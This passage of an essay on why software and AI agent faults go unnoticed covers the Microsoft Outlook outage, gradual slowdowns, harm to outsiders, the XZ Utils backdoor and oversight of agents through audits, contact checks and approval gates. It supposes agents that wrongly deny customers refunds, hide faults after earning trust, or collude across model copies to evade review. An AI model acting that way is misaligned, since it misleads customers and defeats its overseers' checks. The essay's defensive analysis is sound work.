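Engineers usually suspect recent changes first, but doing so didn't help in this outage. Daily Maverick's *Microsoft scrambles as Outlook inbox goes dark* (2026) reports that Microsoft at one point suspected the component that checks servers' health and found no recent change linked to the start of the trouble. An early public statement, quoted by IBTimes Australia, blamed a network capacity upgrade that had caused problems after a recent network change. The later reports traced the outage to the July fix.

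Scattered evidence made the search harder. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*, which describes internal memos reviewed by Reuters, reports that engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 separate chats and that diagnostic data was spread over several tracking systems. Microsoft executive Amanda Silver wrote that this made it difficult to keep a shared record of what the engineers suspected and had decided.

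In iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, Charles Lamanna explains that the usual ways to withdraw a change (rollback, staged exposure and feature flags) could not quickly reverse one that was several months old. Engineers had to build a new update that restored the earlier code. El Cronista reports that they had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and return it to service.

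Microsoft's final report of 20 November corrected two details. According to IBTimes UK, the figure of more than 80% of servers down applies only to North America, and the missing 14% of capacity was out of service for routine work on a new version.

Microsoft has ruled out AI as a cause, so the outage shows only how a fault can go unnoticed. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, accepts this but still treats the outage as a warning. He argues that if a fault can stay hidden for three months in code that people wrote and reviewed carefully, companies should worry about agents' code that nobody has read. He concedes that nobody can point to an outage caused by AI-written code.

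Woodruff is right that more changes bring more hidden faults. But the outage only weakly supports his emphasis on reading code, because the July fault depended on conditions that weren't visible in the code.

The best remedy for a late trigger is to bring it forward, as the billing company does with its nightly trial close. Microsoft could have done the same by running its load tests on newer machines with more cores. This works only for triggers that someone can imagine. For the rest, a company can limit the damage from faults it has not found. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to divide its gateway capacity into smaller, separate zones, so that a failure in one is less likely to spread. Microsoft is also working on load shedding, or refusing some requests so that the servers can handle the others.

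Such safeguards can have hidden defects too. Microsoft already had barriers between groups of gateway servers, but they failed because of what the company calls a separate issue.

Azure AD, Microsoft's sign-in service, had a similar failure in September 2020. ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage* reports that engineers sent an update to an internal test group, but a hidden defect in the staged-rollout system released it to every group at once. Microsoft noticed within five minutes, but the automatic rollback failed because the rollout system's own data was corrupt. Engineers spent the evening repairing the service by hand, and Microsoft afterwards scheduled more rollback drills. Drills can reveal a broken safeguard before an emergency, but they test only the kinds of failure their planners chose.

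When an investigation starts late, the records it needs may already have been deleted, so investigators may know what failed but be unable to find out why. If vulnerabilities in agents' code last four years on average, about 88% of them will still be present when a company deletes a log it has kept for the legal minimum of six months. Even if the company keeps the short log entries for longer, investigators would lack the text that the agent read.

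### When every change is acceptable

Some harm has no single faulty change behind it. Suppose 50 of the billing company's monthly changes each make an invoice take 0.2% longer to produce. No canary of a reasonable size could detect that, and a reviewer would be right to accept each change. After a year, the 600 changes together have made the software more than three times slower:

1.002⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 3.3

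Security faults can build up in a similar way. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* finds that, on average, at least four commits contribute to a vulnerability before it exists. Some of these commits may be harmless on their own and become dangerous only in combination. Others repeat a mistake. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe a flaw in the Linux kernel's Bluetooth drivers that five commits introduced over eight years. The code for several manufacturers' devices lacked checks.

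Teams can also come to accept small failures as normal, and a team that judges each failure separately may never consider their combined effect. IBTimes UK reports that Silver's memo relayed Lamanna's comment that the component behind the outage had experienced "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures". The comment concerns the component's history, not the July defect.

The most useful remedy is to compare the current version with a fixed earlier one, as in the rule for agents that update themselves. In the example, one month's changes slow invoice processing by about 10%, which is enough to measure. The company could run the January version beside the current one every month, but the old version may no longer run on current data once the data format has changed. A fixed limit, such as two seconds per invoice, avoids that problem.

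Neither comparison identifies a change to revert, because all 600 contributed, so someone has to redesign the slow part. The company also has to decide in advance how much decline it will tolerate. Some gradual harms are hard to express as one number. If each of 30 changes gives an agent access to one more system, the company can count the systems, but the danger depends on what the agent could do with all of them together.

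### When no measure shows the harm

Suppose the billing company uses another agent to answer customers' emails, and the agent wrongly tells some customers that they aren't entitled to a refund. Most of them believe the answer and don't write again. The company measures response times, repeat questions and refunds paid, and all three improve. In a canary release, the version that refuses the most refunds would score best on these measures.

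The company needs a separate check on whether the answers are right, because more data of the same kind would not help. For example, someone who knows the refund policy could read a random sample of conversations and decide each case without seeing the agent's conclusion. The company would then count how often the reader and the agent disagreed.

The sampling formula for audits applies here too. If an agent wrongly refuses a refund in 1% of conversations, readers who always notice the error need to read 299 conversations. Readers who notice only one wrongful refusal in 20, perhaps because they rely on the agent's own summary of the case, need to read 5,990. If nobody has considered wrongful refusals as a possible harm, the readers' chance of noticing one may be so close to zero that no sample is large enough.

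Companies can reduce this risk by asking open questions as well as checking a list. They could phone a few customers each month and ask what happened after the agent's reply. This is slow and reaches only people the company knows about.

### When the harm falls on outsiders

Many effects of the November outage would not appear in Microsoft's own measurements, even though the outage itself was obvious. IBTimes Australia reports canceled operations and disrupted urgent referrals, including cancer referrals, in Britain's National Health Service. Law enforcement agencies had trouble processing bail payments. A server can record that an email arrived a day late, but not that a patient's appointment was delayed as a result. The Anderson Economic Group estimated total losses at about $7 billion, which includes only the harms economists can price.

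The same outage also caused a smaller loss that would have been much easier to miss. Microsoft said it eventually delivered all delayed business email, but IBTimes UK reports that some messages to consumer mailboxes expired when the owner had been inactive for more than 30 days. People who rarely open a mailbox are unlikely to report a missing message.

Several agent incidents in 2026 also took a long time to come to light. These were actions agents took during their runs, not faults in merged code. The delays in the table are calculated from the known dates, with a range where only the month is known.

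| Event | How it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent's activity involving the Australian Medicare portal on 18 June | OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September | 44 to 74 days until OpenAI knew, and 84 until it told the government |
| Anthropic's events during evaluations, dating back to April | Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July | 91 to 120 days from an event in April to the disclosure |
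| An event during a test of Google's Gemini in May | Confirmation came in September | 93 to 152 days |

The last two delays are upper limits on the time to discovery, because a company may know about an event for weeks before it discloses or confirms it. In the Medicare case, discovery and disclosure are separate, and the government waited 10 to 40 days after OpenAI knew.

The Australian government heard about the Medicare event from OpenAI, and Anthropic publicly disclosed its own events. Hugging Face, however, itself detected the intrusion into its systems and disclosed it within days. An affected organization can detect an agent's harmful activity on its own only if the activity looks unusual from its side. Otherwise, only the agent's operator has the records to recognize it.

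The operator's best remedy is therefore to check every contact its agents make with outside systems, preferably on the same day. A program can compare each address with a list of those the task requires and send the exceptions to a person. If OpenAI had kept the relevant records for only 30 days, it would have lost them before it learned of the Medicare event. The check is less reliable when the operator misunderstands where its test environment ends, because the operator may then mistake a real outside system for part of the test. Blocking outside connections by default is safer, but an agent that needs the open web can't work under such a block.

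Operators can also make it easy for outsiders to complain, for instance by having agents identify themselves and give a contact address. This helps people who notice a problem, but someone else has to tell those who don't. A fixed deadline for telling them would at least shorten the wait after the operator finds out.

### When someone hides the fault

Most of these methods are designed on the assumption that faults are honest mistakes. The backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools used in many Linux systems, shows how a patient attacker can exploit that assumption. A contributor using the name Jia Tan did useful work on the project for more than two years and gained the authority to publish releases. In February 2024, a release contained a hidden way into some of the systems that installed it.

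Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor about five weeks later. He was measuring the performance of something else when he noticed that remote logins were slightly slow and used too much processing power, so a slightly faster backdoor might have gone unnoticed for much longer. He published his findings on 29 March, before the affected versions had reached most systems.

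The XZ Utils case shows the weakness of giving trusted contributors less review, as a company does when it lets its most reliable agent merge changes alone. An agent could earn that trust faster than a person, because all copies of a model share one track record and may need only a few months to make thousands of good changes. The XZ Utils contributor was human, though, so the case can't show how likely an agent is to hide a fault.

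Concealment also undermines the sampling formula. The billing company's random audit covers about 15% of changes. If auditors have a 5% chance of recognizing a deliberately hidden fault, they have about a 0.7% chance of finding any particular one. Auditing every change would raise this only to 5%. The company could measure the auditors' recognition rate by planting known faults only if whoever planted them was as good at hiding them as the person or agent it fears.

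The best defense is to prevent any single contributor from completing a release. One person or agent writes a change, another approves it, and a separate system builds the release from the approved code, so nothing can be added after approval. Risky changes should get the same review regardless of the author's record. These measures make it harder to hide a fault, but not impossible, because two accounts may belong to the same person, and two copies of the same AI model may miss the same faults or work together. A company may have to bar agents from writing its most sensitive code.

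### When detection comes too late to help

Sometimes a company finds a fault quickly but still too late to prevent the harm. If the email agent sends one customer's bank details to another, an audit the next morning can only confirm the leak. In the formula for when an audit pays for itself, q is the chance that a fault has not yet done its harm when it is found. With the earlier figures, cutting q from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the threshold from $20,000 to $200,000. When q is zero, an audit can't pay for itself by preventing that harm, although it may prevent the next case.

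One remedy is to delay the action's effect. The company could hold the agent's emails for an hour before sending them, so that it can still cancel an email if an automatic check finds another customer's account number in it. The delay is useless without a check, and it doesn't suit urgent messages. Sending letters in small groups also helps, because the company can fix a fault found after the first 100 before it sends the other 9,900, but those 100 customers still receive the wrong letter.

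If even a few cases of a harm would be unacceptable, the company needs someone to approve the action before the agent takes it, though not every action needs approval. If the agent sends 10,000 emails a month and 200 of them carry an attachment to an address it has never used before, checking those 200 at two minutes each takes less than seven hours. This check will still miss a confidential file sent to a familiar address, and someone who approves hundreds of harmless emails may stop reading them.

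Prior approval also requires a person who can recognize the harm in advance. An approver can see that an email contains bank details, but may not realize that an unusual command will delete the only copy of a customer's records. If an effect can't be undone and the approver can't reliably predict it, the company can only prevent it by not giving the agent permission to take that action.
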